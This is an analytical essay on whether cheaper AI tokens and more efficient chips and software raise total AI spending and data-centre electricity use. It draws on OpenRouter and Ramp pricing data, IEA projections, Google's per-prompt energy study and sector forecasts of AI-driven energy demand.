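*Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) reports that American weavers needed about 98% less labour per yard of cotton cloth in 1900 than in 1800, yet there were more weavers. Cloth output must therefore have grown more than fiftyfold, partly because the population had grown about fourteenfold. Employment in textiles, steel and car making rose for decades while machines replaced labour, then fell even though productivity kept improving.

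Bessen argues that this happens because people value some uses of a good more than others. When cloth was very expensive, many people owned a single set of clothes. As the price fell, they could afford more uses, such as a change of clothes, then curtains and upholstery, and demand grew faster than productivity. Once most of the valuable uses were affordable, the elasticity fell below 1. Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, found a similar rise and fall in how strongly British demand for energy services responded to income.

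Bessen was explaining jobs, which can start to decline long before total harm does. Employment falls once the elasticity of demand drops below 1, but people may still be buying more cloth. If machines save only labour, as in the T-shirt example, total harm keeps rising until sales stop growing. Saturation in Bessen's sense is therefore much more reassuring about technology that saves energy than about technology that saves labour.

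Spending gives a first indication of which phase of demand a good is in today. If people spend a growing share of their income on it as it gets cheaper, demand is probably still in the early phase, as it was for light between 1800 and 1850. A falling share is harder to interpret. By 1800, light had become much cheaper over fifty years but use had not grown, so an observer could easily have concluded that the British had all the light they wanted.

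The habits of rich households also suggest which goods people would use more of if prices fell. Rich households eat about as many calories as average ones, but they fly much more. In a wealthy country, cheaper food would therefore add little to the amount people eat, while cheaper flights could add a lot of air traffic. AI may make legal advice, private tuition and custom software cheaper, and people could also use much more of these. Providing more of them would take little extra material, and most of the added resource use would probably be electricity for computing.

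## How buyers of AI respond to falling prices

The price of light in Britain fell about 6,000-fold between 1750 and 2000. Language models have become cheaper much faster. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Businesses now use far more tokens, but models have also improved a great deal, so only part of the growth is a response to price. Most attempts to measure that part use data from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models from different companies.

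### How sellers set token prices

Developers usually connect their software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends text to the model and returns its answer. Sellers charge per million tokens, with separate rates for the prompt and the answer. Answer tokens typically cost about three times as much as prompt tokens, because a model can process a prompt in one pass but has to generate its answer one token at a time. Sellers give large discounts for cached text, such as instructions that a customer sends repeatedly, because the model doesn't have to process it again.

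The average price a firm pays therefore depends on how it uses a model. Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for American businesses, found that its customers paid well below list prices in April 2026. They paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $0.07 for the much smaller GPT-5-nano and $2.31 for the older GPT-4o.

The developer of a closed model controls who may run it and usually keeps its price unchanged while it is on sale. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine the models' answers, so any company with enough chips can run the models and compete on price. In the data that Demirer and colleagues collected, open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores.

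Sellers rarely change the price of an existing model. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) found that 76% of 421 paid models kept the same price for 90 days. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 129 price cuts and 123 increases that month. These counts give a little-used model as much weight as a popular one. Still, they suggest that the average price falls largely because buyers move to cheaper models.

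### The price of a fixed ability and the average price

Despite the 1,000-fold fall, the average price that developers paid on OpenRouter hardly changed in 2025. Prompt tokens stayed close to $1 per million, and answer tokens fluctuated between about $2 and $4. Buyers were moving to better models. If each new model launches at $3 per million tokens, someone who always uses the newest one keeps paying $3, even if last year's model now costs 30 cents.

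In 2026, by contrast, many firms steered their staff towards cheaper models. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that firms using Ramp paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 by September, though OpenAI and Anthropic had also cut some prices. The most advanced models' share of usage dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month.

A task can get more expensive even while tokens get cheaper. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes how leading models have, since late 2024, increasingly worked through problems in many steps before answering. Customers pay for those extra tokens. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used 218 million output tokens on one set of benchmarks at its maximum effort setting and about a tenth as many at low effort. It also cites research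 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

Estimates of elasticity depend heavily on which price is used. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a task at a fixed level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Google's API handled 4.6 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, which would imply an elasticity of 0.6 at that rate of decline. OpenRouter's growth of about 27-fold a year would imply 1.3. The average price barely moved in 2025, so using it does not give a meaningful elasticity. Dubach, who made the comparison, concedes that it proves nothing by itself, because Google does not sell its tokens at Epoch AI's fixed-performance price.

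### Price differences between providers

Demirer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of price from that of quality. When they compared all the open models on OpenRouter, a 1% lower price went with only 0.55% more use, an elasticity of 0.55. This understates the response, because better models tend to be more expensive and more popular. They therefore compared companies that offered the same open model at different prices, and tracked how each company's sales changed when its price moved relative to the others' prices. This comparison gave an elasticity of 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5.

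This figure mostly measures buyers switching between sellers. Suppose ten companies each sell 100 tokens of the same model, and one cuts its price by 10%. At an elasticity of 1.11, it would sell about 112 tokens. If 10 of the extra 12 came from buyers switching from the other nine companies, total sales would rise only from 1,000 to 1,002. The average price would fall by about 1% and total use would rise by 0.2%, so the elasticity of the whole market would be about 0.2.

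OpenRouter's software, rather than its customers, did some of the switching. It chooses the provider for anyone who has not picked one, and the company has since explained that it used to send most of this traffic to the cheapest. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They expect total demand to respond much less to price, so they see their result as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run.

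Day-to-day price differences between AI providers don't show how buyers respond in the long run. A firm needs time to decide whether to use a language model at all, and more time to build a product around it, so it won't do either because one provider is slightly cheaper for a day. A lasting 90% price fall could have a much larger effect than these differences suggest.

Demirer and colleagues also studied the release of new models and found signs that some releases increase total use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost token for token. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, seemed to add to total use without taking much from its competitors. But with no comparison group, they could not rule out that the increase came from a large new customer joining OpenRouter at the same time.

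### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A sale in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenAI had launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on July 9: the cheap Luna, the mid-range Terra and the powerful Sol. OpenRouter customers got Luna and Terra at half price from July 27 to August 14. On July 30 OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, which brought the total discounts to 90% and 60%. Sol's price did not change. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the sale with the weeks before. The last column here multiplies the change in use by the change in price, leaving out the first three days, when the discounts were smaller.

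| Model | Fall in price | Daily tokens | Approximate change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8-fold | +38% |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6-fold | +124% |
| Sol | none | 1.1-fold | +11% |

These figures imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. Price strongly affected which model people used. Sol's use also jumped immediately when it got a 50% discount on August 17.

The effect on total use was much smaller. OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled, while its share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose 1.75-fold, from 7.1% to 12.4%. Total use therefore grew by at most about 15%, and some of that growth would have happened anyway. Luna and Terra gained 7.1 percentage points of share, 5.3 from competitors and 1.9 from OpenAI's other models (figures are rounded). Competitors' use still rose slightly, so the discounts may have slowed its growth or added new use. We can't tell which without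 knowing how fast competitors' use would have grown without the discounts.

Luna and Terra were also less than three weeks old when the sale began, so their use would probably have grown even without it. Sol is a useful comparison because it launched on the same day as they did, but developers may take up a flagship model and a budget model at different speeds. The price of Luna and Terra doubled when the sale ended, yet their use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale. It is more likely that customers who had tried the models were still building them into their products than that the higher price increased demand. About 32% of the customers who had used Luna or Terra during the sale used them again in those six days.

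### OpenRouter's figures for 2026

The longest series, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), runs from the week of January 5 to the week of November 16, 2026. Over that period, OpenRouter's paid tokens grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold, while the average price per token fell by 83%.

OpenRouter also publishes an elasticity measure, which compares the growth in use with the fall in price. It was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16. In the latest four weeks, the price fell by 28% from the previous four, tokens rose by 39% and spending did not grow, which implies an elasticity of about 1. If buyers had not responded to price, spending would have fallen by 28%. Kedrosky (2026), an investor, therefore misread the figures when writing in *Chart of the Day* that the elasticity was falling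 "ever closer to zero".

OpenRouter's measure treats all the growth in use as a response to price, so it is not an elasticity in the sense used so far. The table shows how much the estimate changes if part of the 44-fold increase would have happened even at January's prices.

| Growth in tokens without any fall in price | Further growth caused by lower prices | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44-fold | 2.2 |
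| 3-fold | 14.7-fold | 1.5 |
| 7.6-fold | 5.8-fold | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 2.2-fold | 0.4 |

Spending grew 7.6-fold. If use would have grown by more than that had prices stayed at January's level, the true elasticity is below 1. Otherwise, it is 1 or higher.

Growth of that size is quite possible. Software agents call a model many times to complete a task. They accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Cheaper tokens made agents more affordable, but agents also spread because models became good enough to finish longer tasks. Agents can also lower the average price, because they tend to resend the same text and get the discount for cached tokens. Growth in use may therefore have caused some of the fall in price.

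A change in the mix of models has a similar effect. Suppose a developer buys 1 million tokens from a model priced at $5 per million, then finds a new use for a model priced at $0.50 per million and buys 9 million tokens from it as well. The developer's use has grown tenfold and the average price per million tokens has fallen from $5 to $0.95. This looks like an elasticity of 1.4, although neither model's price has changed.

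This is roughly what happened on OpenRouter. Chinese open models went from a small fraction of its use to more than half after March (Asplund, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*). By September, about 80% of its tokens went to models priced below $1 per million prompt tokens (Selland, 2026, *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*). Many of the buyers probably chose those models because they were cheap, so price still mattered. But we can't tell from the average price what any particular buyer would have done if their own model had become cheaper.

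OpenRouter's figures also leave out subscriptions, free models and anything customers buy directly from AI companies. A developer who switches from buying directly to using OpenRouter appears in the data as new demand.

### Do cheaper tokens raise spending on AI?

Investors care how buyers respond to falling prices because AI companies need revenue to pay for the expensive data centres they are building. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who called rising AI budgets "Jevons paradox in action". Token prices had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, and spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. These two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity. But Roytburg reports that another investment firm, Citadel Securities, noted in June that an index of spending on language models had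 started to fall.

Ramp's records show both increases and cuts in AI spending by the heaviest buyers. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* draws on payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. The 1% of firms that spent most on AI per employee spent about $7,450 per employee a month, 14.1% more than the month before, while the median firm spent $11.38. In August 2026, however, the top 1% cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. That group accounts for about 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses, so a few heavy users can raise or lower the total.

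Dubach suggests that spending might stay flat because budgets are set in advance. For example, a bank has approved $2 million for reviewing contracts with AI, and the price of tokens falls tenfold. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts, but its head of operations would struggle to argue that a cheaper product deserves a bigger budget. The bank's demand therefore has a price elasticity of exactly 1 until the next budget. After that, the bank might find other uses for AI and spend more, or run out of contracts and spend less.

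Spending on Ramp has clearly risen over a longer period. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, reported in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that token use had grown 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, and calculated an elasticity of 4.3 from a 43% fall in price. But those two increases imply that the average price fell by 58%, which would lower the elasticity to 2.8. Both elasticities, like OpenRouter's measure, are calculated as if lower prices caused all the growth in token use.

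Anthropic's revenue is the strongest sign that total spending has continued to grow. It rose 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tunguz. In the third quarter alone it was $17 billion, according to Anthropic's securities filing in November. That was about 47% more than in the second quarter, down from growth of about 144% the quarter before. Ramp's data would miss much of this revenue, because nearly half of it comes through cloud companies' marketplaces.

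Tunguz infers an elasticity "well above 1.0" from the jump in Anthropic's sales after Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost of a task in November 2025. But the new model was also more capable, and one company can grow by taking customers from others, as OpenAI did with Luna and Terra. Anthropic's revenue is good evidence that customers were willing to spend a lot more on AI in 2026, but it does little to show whether lower prices were the reason.

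### When more tokens mean more electricity

Demirer and colleagues define the Jevons paradox in AI as an increase in total spending. Electricity use grows at the same rate as spending only if electricity per token falls as fast as the price. In that case, electricity use on OpenRouter would have grown 7.6-fold in 2026. If electricity per token had not changed, electricity use would have grown 44-fold. Electricity per token would have had to fall by 97.7% to keep the total constant. Google has reported a reduction close to that for a median prompt, 33-fold or 97%.

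Only part of the fall in GPT-5.6's price may have come from using less electricity. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* presents the July cuts as savings passed on to customers. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI achieved those savings partly by using Sol to find calculations that it could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, so that chips spent less time idle. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models, which could have led OpenAI to accept a smaller profit. The half-price sale on OpenRouter did not change the computation, so any token that a customer bought only because of the sale used as much electricity as one sold at full price.

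Reading a cached token takes much less computation than writing a new one, and a small model needs less computation per token than a large one. So if a developer moves a job from Sol to Luna and uses twice as many tokens, electricity use may still fall. If the developer keeps the job on Sol and adds a new one on Luna, electricity use rises, but by a smaller percentage than the number of tokens. The growth of agents on OpenRouter probably involved a lot of new work, so it likely increased electricity use. The size of the increase depends on which models did the work and how much of their input was cached.

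## Metered electricity use of data centres

Electricity bills and counts of servers measure electricity use more directly than token counts do. Data centres, which house the servers for AI and most other online services, used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (April 2026). Their consumption barely grew for most of the 2010s, although they were doing several times as much computing by the end of the decade. Consumption is now growing fast, even though a given AI task takes far less energy than it did a year or two ago.

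### The flat years

Masanet and colleagues (2020) estimated that the world's data centres used roughly 205 TWh of electricity in 2018, about 6% more than in 2010, while the amount of computation grew by 550%. These figures imply that the electricity needed for each unit of computation fell by about 84%, or 20% a year. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) start from the same figures in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*.

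During the dot-com boom around 2000, some forecasters predicted that the internet would drive up electricity use steeply, but it didn't. Luccioni and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Koomey and Masanet, which blamed poor data, flawed methods and inaccurate reporting, and found that the forecasts had missed large improvements in efficiency. Khazzoom had criticised forecasters for the opposite mistake of counting efficiency gains but ignoring the growth in use. Someone in 2010 who correctly predicted the amount of computing done in 2018, but assumed no efficiency gains, would have forecast electricity use of about 1,260 TWh, six times the actual figure.

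Much of the saving came from combining the work of servers that had been doing very little. A company might have kept separate machines for its email, website and payroll, each nearly idle for most of the day but still drawing power. Virtualisation software lets one machine act as several, so these programs can share it. Suppose a server draws 100 watts when idle and 200 at full load. Ten servers at 10% load draw 1,100 watts in total. Two servers at 50% load can do the same work for 300 watts. Moving everything onto one fully loaded server would save only another 100 watts, after which combining servers could save no more.

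Cooling improved too. Engineers track it with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. The IEA puts PUE at 1.5–1.7 in older sites and 1.1–1.2 in the best large ones. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of the electricity for the same computing. Google's average is 1.09, so eliminating cooling and other overheads entirely would save Google only another 8%.

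Very large data centres made both improvements easier, and companies moved much of their computing there from their own server rooms, a move they can make only once. Some savings remain, since the average PUE in a 2025 industry survey was still 1.54. A typical site would use 29% less electricity if it matched Google's PUE, but about two years of growth at the 2025 rate would offset that saving. A building's design also largely determines how it is cooled.

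Wiesner and colleagues argue that consumption can no longer stay flat because efficiency gains are approaching physical limits and demand for AI has no natural ceiling. The first reason does not explain the recent growth. The IEA reports that leading AI chips have done 30–40% more computing per watt each year over the past decade, so energy per calculation fell by 23–29% a year, compared with 20% a year when consumption was flat. Improvements in AI software add to these savings. Any change around 2020 was therefore mainly in demand.

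### Growth since the AI boom

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total electricity demand grew by about 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). AI-focused sites, which have large numbers of specialised chips, used about 50% more. Over the same year, model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. The IEA also estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

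The table shows the IEA's totals and central projection. The figures for AI-focused sites in 2024 and 2025 are rough because they are worked back from its growth rates.

| Electricity use (TWh) | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | about 100 | about 150 | 465 |
| Other data centres | about 315 | about 335 | 485 |
| **All data centres** | **415** | **485** | **950** |

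AI-focused sites accounted for roughly 50 of the 70 TWh that data centres added to their annual electricity use in 2025. But use by other data centres also grew by about 6% that year, as much as the whole industry's had grown over an earlier eight-year period, and they account for about a third of the projected increase to 2030. So AI is the main reason for the growth but probably not the only one.

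The IEA has since raised its projection slightly. In one of the main scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, data centres use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026).

The IEA calculates these global totals by counting the servers that manufacturers ship and estimating how much electricity they use, not by reading meters. Company reports are closer to metered data, but the four largest operators (Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta) used only 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the total. Even that figure is partly an estimate, because the IEA had to work out Amazon's share from its water use.

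### Google's electricity per prompt

Google's unusually detailed study of its Gemini apps, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The researchers recorded the power drawn by the servers running Gemini, added the electricity for idle backup machines and cooling, and divided by the number of prompts. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh. The measurement excludes model training, the internet connection and the user's device.

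The 33-fold fall over the previous year implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh at the start of that year. Better models cut energy use per prompt by a factor of 23 and busier machines by a factor of 1.4, which together explain nearly all of the fall.

Google's median energy per prompt can fall even if no model becomes more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that average, and report the average for the model that answers the middle prompt. If Google ran one small model and one large one, and the small model's share of prompts rose from 45% to 55%, the median would drop from the large model's average to the small model's. Some of the 33-fold fall may have happened this way, since Google lists smaller models such as Gemini Flash among the causes.

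Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of long prompts and little-used models take a disproportionate share of the energy. The median is sensible for describing a typical prompt, but calculating total electricity use from the number of prompts requires the average, which reflects the energy used by these outliers. Google also cautions that the figure will change as it adds new models and people use chatbots differently.

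The measurement ran from May 2024 to May 2025. Google's electricity use rose by 27% in 2024, according to SDG News' *Google's 2025 Environmental Report Reveals AI-Driven Climate Impact Amid Soaring Energy Demand* (2025), and by 37% in 2025, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* by Brandt (2026), the company's chief sustainability officer. Its data centres alone used 42 TWh in 2025, more than double their 2022 consumption (S&P Global, 2026) and 11.8 TWh more than in 2024 (New Project Media, *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*).

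The 33-fold fall and the 37% rise do not establish a Jevons paradox, because text prompts are probably a small part of Google's electricity use. Suppose Gemini answered 10 billion prompts a day, which the IEA says is comparable to all the world's internet searches. At the median of 0.24 Wh each, they would use 0.9 TWh a year, or 2% of what Google's data centres used in 2025. Even if the average prompt used four times as much as the median, the share would be below 10%. The rest goes to other uses, such as search, cloud computing and training. The IEA complains that no company has explained how it will divide its planned capacity between such uses.

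Brandt reports that Google's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025 even though it used more electricity. That figure gives Google credit for the renewable energy it buys. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* shows that Google's purchased energy caused 2.8 million tonnes of emissions with this credit, but 15.1 million tonnes based on the average emissions of the local grids. Emissions from Google's supply chain, which includes the manufacture of servers, grew by 25%. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's total emissions and water use reached record levels.

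### Agents, reasoning and video

People are also using AI for tasks that take more energy. Reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer, and agents, which call a model many times per task, can use more energy per request even as energy per token falls. According to the IEA, generating an image can take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much.

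In the IEA's comparison of text and agent tasks, the chips' energy use ranged from 0.05 Wh for a short text answer to 50 Wh, a thousand times as much, for an agent with reasoning switched on. The agent called the model only four to six times, and many real agents call it more often. These are rough estimates from open models under test conditions, and a company that runs its own models efficiently would probably use less.

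With a range this wide, a small change in what people ask for can outweigh a large efficiency gain. In a hypothetical case where every kind of task becomes ten times more efficient, total energy use could still rise if 2% of requests switched from short text answers to agent tasks that need a thousand times as much energy.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short text prompts | 1,000 at 1 Wh | 980 at 0.1 Wh |
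| Agent tasks | 0 | 20 at 100 Wh |
| Median energy per request | 1 Wh | 0.1 Wh |
| **Total energy** | **1,000 Wh** | **2,098 Wh** |

Total energy use has doubled, even though the number of requests has not changed and the median energy per request has fallen by 90%. A company could truthfully report the median without revealing that its total energy use had risen.

Agents also weaken one of the limits that slowed earlier growth. People have only so many hours to search the web or watch videos, but an agent can keep working while its user sleeps. Customers will still stop buying more computation when the improvement is worth less than it costs. Wiesner and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the demand for reasoning when they call it "virtually unbounded" on the grounds that extra computation keeps improving the answers. Because the limit is now money instead of attention, falling prices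 matter more than they did for video streaming.

### Does efficiency cause the growth?

Luccioni and colleagues argue that AI is subject to direct rebound. They were responding to claims that efficiency would solve the problem, such as the 2022 prediction by Patterson and colleagues that the carbon footprint of training AI models would "plateau, then shrink". Luccioni and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although the chips had become more efficient. Data centres' total electricity use also rose while their cooling improved.

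They were right that efficiency gains alone would not stop consumption from growing. But the evidence doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth. Chips and cooling also improved between 2010 and 2018, when consumption hardly changed. And after the success of ChatGPT, technology companies would have wanted many more chips even if the new ones had been no more efficient. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that growth caused by AI is hard to separate from growth that would have happened anyway, and call on companies to release more data.

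Rebound is hard to measure mainly because it depends on how much electricity data centres would have used without the efficiency gains, which nobody can meter, although better data would help. Even the years when electricity use stayed flat are ambiguous evidence about rebound. The table uses figures from Masanet and colleagues and varies only the assumption about how much computing people would have bought at 2010 efficiency.

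| Growth in computing without efficiency gains, 2010–2018 | Electricity use in 2018 without the gains | Actual use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 193 TWh | 205 TWh | 107% |
| 2-fold | 387 TWh | 205 TWh | 44% |
| 4-fold | 774 TWh | 205 TWh | 12% |
| 6.5-fold (the actual growth) | 1,257 TWh | 205 TWh | 0% |

The data for these years are compatible with anything from no rebound to slight backfire, so they do not prove that efficiency works, although people often cite them as proof. The top and bottom rows are both unlikely, because computing would surely have grown somewhat without better servers, and it would not have grown 6.5-fold if the electricity and equipment for it had cost several times as much.

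Efficiency gains at AI-focused sites backfired in 2025 only if the sites' electricity use would have grown by less than 50% without them. With so many new users, it might well have grown by more. But if each task had needed ten times as much computation, it would have cost far more to run, and companies would not have offered so much of it free or at low prices. At Google's May 2024 rate of 8 Wh per prompt, the 10 billion daily prompts in the earlier example would use 29 TWh a year, nearly as much as all of Google's data centres used in 2024. Google would not have served that many prompts at that rate, so we can't count the whole difference between 29 and 0.9 TWh as a saving.

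Companies and forecasters often estimate the savings from efficiency without accounting for the growth it causes. Brandt estimates that Google's carbon footprint in 2025 would have been five times larger without more efficient hardware and software and purchases of clean energy. The comparison is with a scenario in which Google took no action, which exaggerates the saving to the extent that efficiency made Google's growth affordable. The IEA's "High Efficiency Case" has a similar weakness, because it assumes the same demand for AI as the central projection, and therefore no rebound from the additional efficiency. Yet elsewhere in the same report, the IEA writes that efficiency gains are "fuelling broader adoption", which it calls the Jevons paradox. It does not estimate how much of the adoption they explain.

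#### Saving electricity or saving chips

The breakeven elasticity can at least show which efficiency gains are likely to lead to growth. According to the IEA, an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 to build and equip for each kilowatt of capacity. Spread over five years, roughly the life of a chip, that is about $9,000 a year. A kilowatt running constantly uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $700 at 8 cents each, or only about 7% of the combined annual cost.

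If a new chip does the same work with slightly less electricity and costs the same to buy, AI becomes only a little cheaper. The breakeven elasticity is then about 14, so backfire is very unlikely. Better software reduces cost much more, because a model that needs half as many calculations uses half as much chip time as well as half as much electricity. Cost and energy use therefore fall by about the same proportion, and the breakeven elasticity is about 1.

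Most of Google's 33-fold efficiency gain came from software improvements. Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI fall both above and below 1, so these improvements could well have increased total electricity use, but nobody has shown that they did. Luccioni and colleagues' rebound argument is therefore more convincing for better models than for better cooling, although their own examples are about hardware.

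### What supply bottlenecks do to rebound

These calculations assume that companies can build as many data centres as customers will pay for, which they currently can't. The IEA reports waits of two to three years for transformers, around five for gas turbines and up to ten for grid connections in many places. AI chips also need special memory, and manufacturers can supply enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Brandt also mentions long waits for grid connections.

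If a data centre has more customers than it can serve and its engineers make its model twice as efficient, the owner will keep all the machines running and answer twice as many requests. Electricity use stays the same, so the whole expected saving disappears. Rebound is 100% and can't go higher until the owner can add more machines.

For improvements to the chips themselves, the result depends on what is scarce:

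| What limits growth | Software that needs fewer calculations | Chips that draw less power |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | No saving, because the machines stay busy | No saving, because the owner adds more chips |
| Supply of chips | No saving, because the machines stay busy | Full saving, because there are no extra chips to add |
| Customer demand | Depends on the price elasticity | Depends on the price elasticity |

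The chip shortage is unlikely to produce the full saving, because new AI servers tend to draw more power than old ones and do much more computing with it. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025.

Shortages can also stop a cost reduction from reaching buyers. If customers are waiting for capacity, its owner can keep the price up and take the saving as profit. Demand then responds less immediately, but building new data centres becomes more attractive. Large technology companies and specialist data centre firms plan to spend about $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025, most of it on data centres.

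The bottlenecks therefore slow growth in electricity use for a few years but may not prevent it. The IEA considers its fastest-growth scenario less likely before 2030 because of them, but thinks consumption could rise more than expected once they ease. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and a grid connection often takes longer. So if an efficiency gain in 2026 leads companies to build more data centres, the extra electricity use may not appear in the figures until 2028 or later.

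## Forecasting the effect of AI on energy use in other industries

Data centre statistics leave out the energy used by the companies that adopt AI. If a haulage firm cuts its costs with AI and wins more business, the extra diesel appears only in its fuel bills. Nobody has measured such effects across a whole economy yet, so researchers have to forecast them. In the most detailed forecast, He and colleagues estimate that if American businesses adopted AI fully, their buildings, factories and commercial vehicles would use 2.16 quads more energy a year, with a 90% range of 0.52 to 4.12. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 293 TWh.

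He and colleagues argue that energy planners are neglecting the larger part of AI's footprint, because US data centres used only about 0.6 quads in 2023. That comparison understates the relative importance of data centres. The IEA expects US data centres to use about 1.5 quads by 2030, when most factories will probably still be far from fully adopting AI. Data centres also run on electricity, and power stations that burn fuel need roughly two units of fuel energy to generate one unit of electricity.

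### From jobs to energy

He et al. start with jobs because other researchers had already scored 923 occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could take over or speed up. They assign each occupation to the sector where most of its work happens. For example, lawyers belong to commercial buildings, machine operators to industry and truck drivers to transport. They then average the scores within each sector, weighted by employment, and multiply the result by the sector's energy use. The average for industry is 24%, so they count about 4.5 of the 18.9 quads that factories use as exposed to AI.

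This method treats all workers in a sector as responsible for the same amount of energy, so someone who programs machine tools counts as much as someone who runs a furnace. As a check, He and colleagues gave full weight to jobs that control energy-using equipment and only 15% to ordinary office jobs. Exposed energy in commercial buildings dropped from 4.2 to 1.2 quads, but the figures for industry and transport hardly changed, and the forecast total increase was 2.22 quads. The mapping from jobs to energy is crude, but the forecast doesn't depend much on it.

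Exposure is also a poor guide to current use. Based on how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work, He and colleagues estimate that about 1.4 quads of energy are already exposed, of which 1.14 are in commercial buildings. AI use in factories and transport has barely begun.

### The equation

For each sector, He and colleagues calculate:

change in energy use = adoption × exposed energy × [(1 − a)(1 + g) − 1] + energy for new services

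As before, a is the share by which AI reduces the energy needed per unit of activity, g is the growth in activity, and adoption runs from 0 to 1. In industry, the middle values are 17.4% for a and 54.5% for g. Exposed energy use therefore rises by 27.6% (0.826 × 1.545 = 1.276), or 1.25 quads.

The table shows the results at full adoption. The three rows of percentages are calculated from the medians of the ranges that He and colleagues chose for their inputs.

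| | Commercial buildings | Industry | Commercial transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use, 2018–2021 data (quads) | 6.8 | 18.9 | 10.2 |
| Exposed to AI (quads) | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Fall in energy per unit of activity | 15% | 17% | 21% |
| Growth in activity | 12% | 55% | 67% |
| Growth needed to cancel the saving | 18% | 21% | 27% |
| **Change in energy use (quads)** | **−0.22** | **+1.25** | **+1.12** |
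| 90% range (quads) | −0.50 to +0.08 | +0.49 to +2.19 | +0.40 to +2.02 |

The last term of the equation covers services that don't exist yet, such as deliveries by robot. He and colleagues leave it out of their total because they expect such services to develop over decades, beyond the forecast period. They also apply the growth in activity only to exposed energy, although a factory that makes more steel needs more energy at every stage, including those that AI hasn't changed. Both choices make the forecast increase in energy use smaller than it might be.

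### Assumptions about demand

No study has measured rebound from AI in any of these sectors, so He and colleagues draw on research on other technologies. They assume that activity grows by 30–100% where AI takes over a task entirely and by 2–20% where it only assists a worker. They multiply this growth by a factor for how strongly customers respond to lower costs. The factor is 0.3–0.7 for commercial buildings, where demand for heating and office space is nearly saturated, and 1.5–2.5 for industry and transport.

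The breakeven value of this multiplier is about 0.8 in all three sectors. The assumed range for commercial buildings is entirely below 0.8 and the range for industry and transport is entirely above it, so the choice of ranges largely decided which sectors would save energy. He and colleagues then drew random values from all their ranges 10,000 times, and energy use in industry and transport rose in over 99% of the draws. They acknowledge that this is not a 99% probability of an increase. It means only that energy use rises under almost every combination of values within their assumed ranges.

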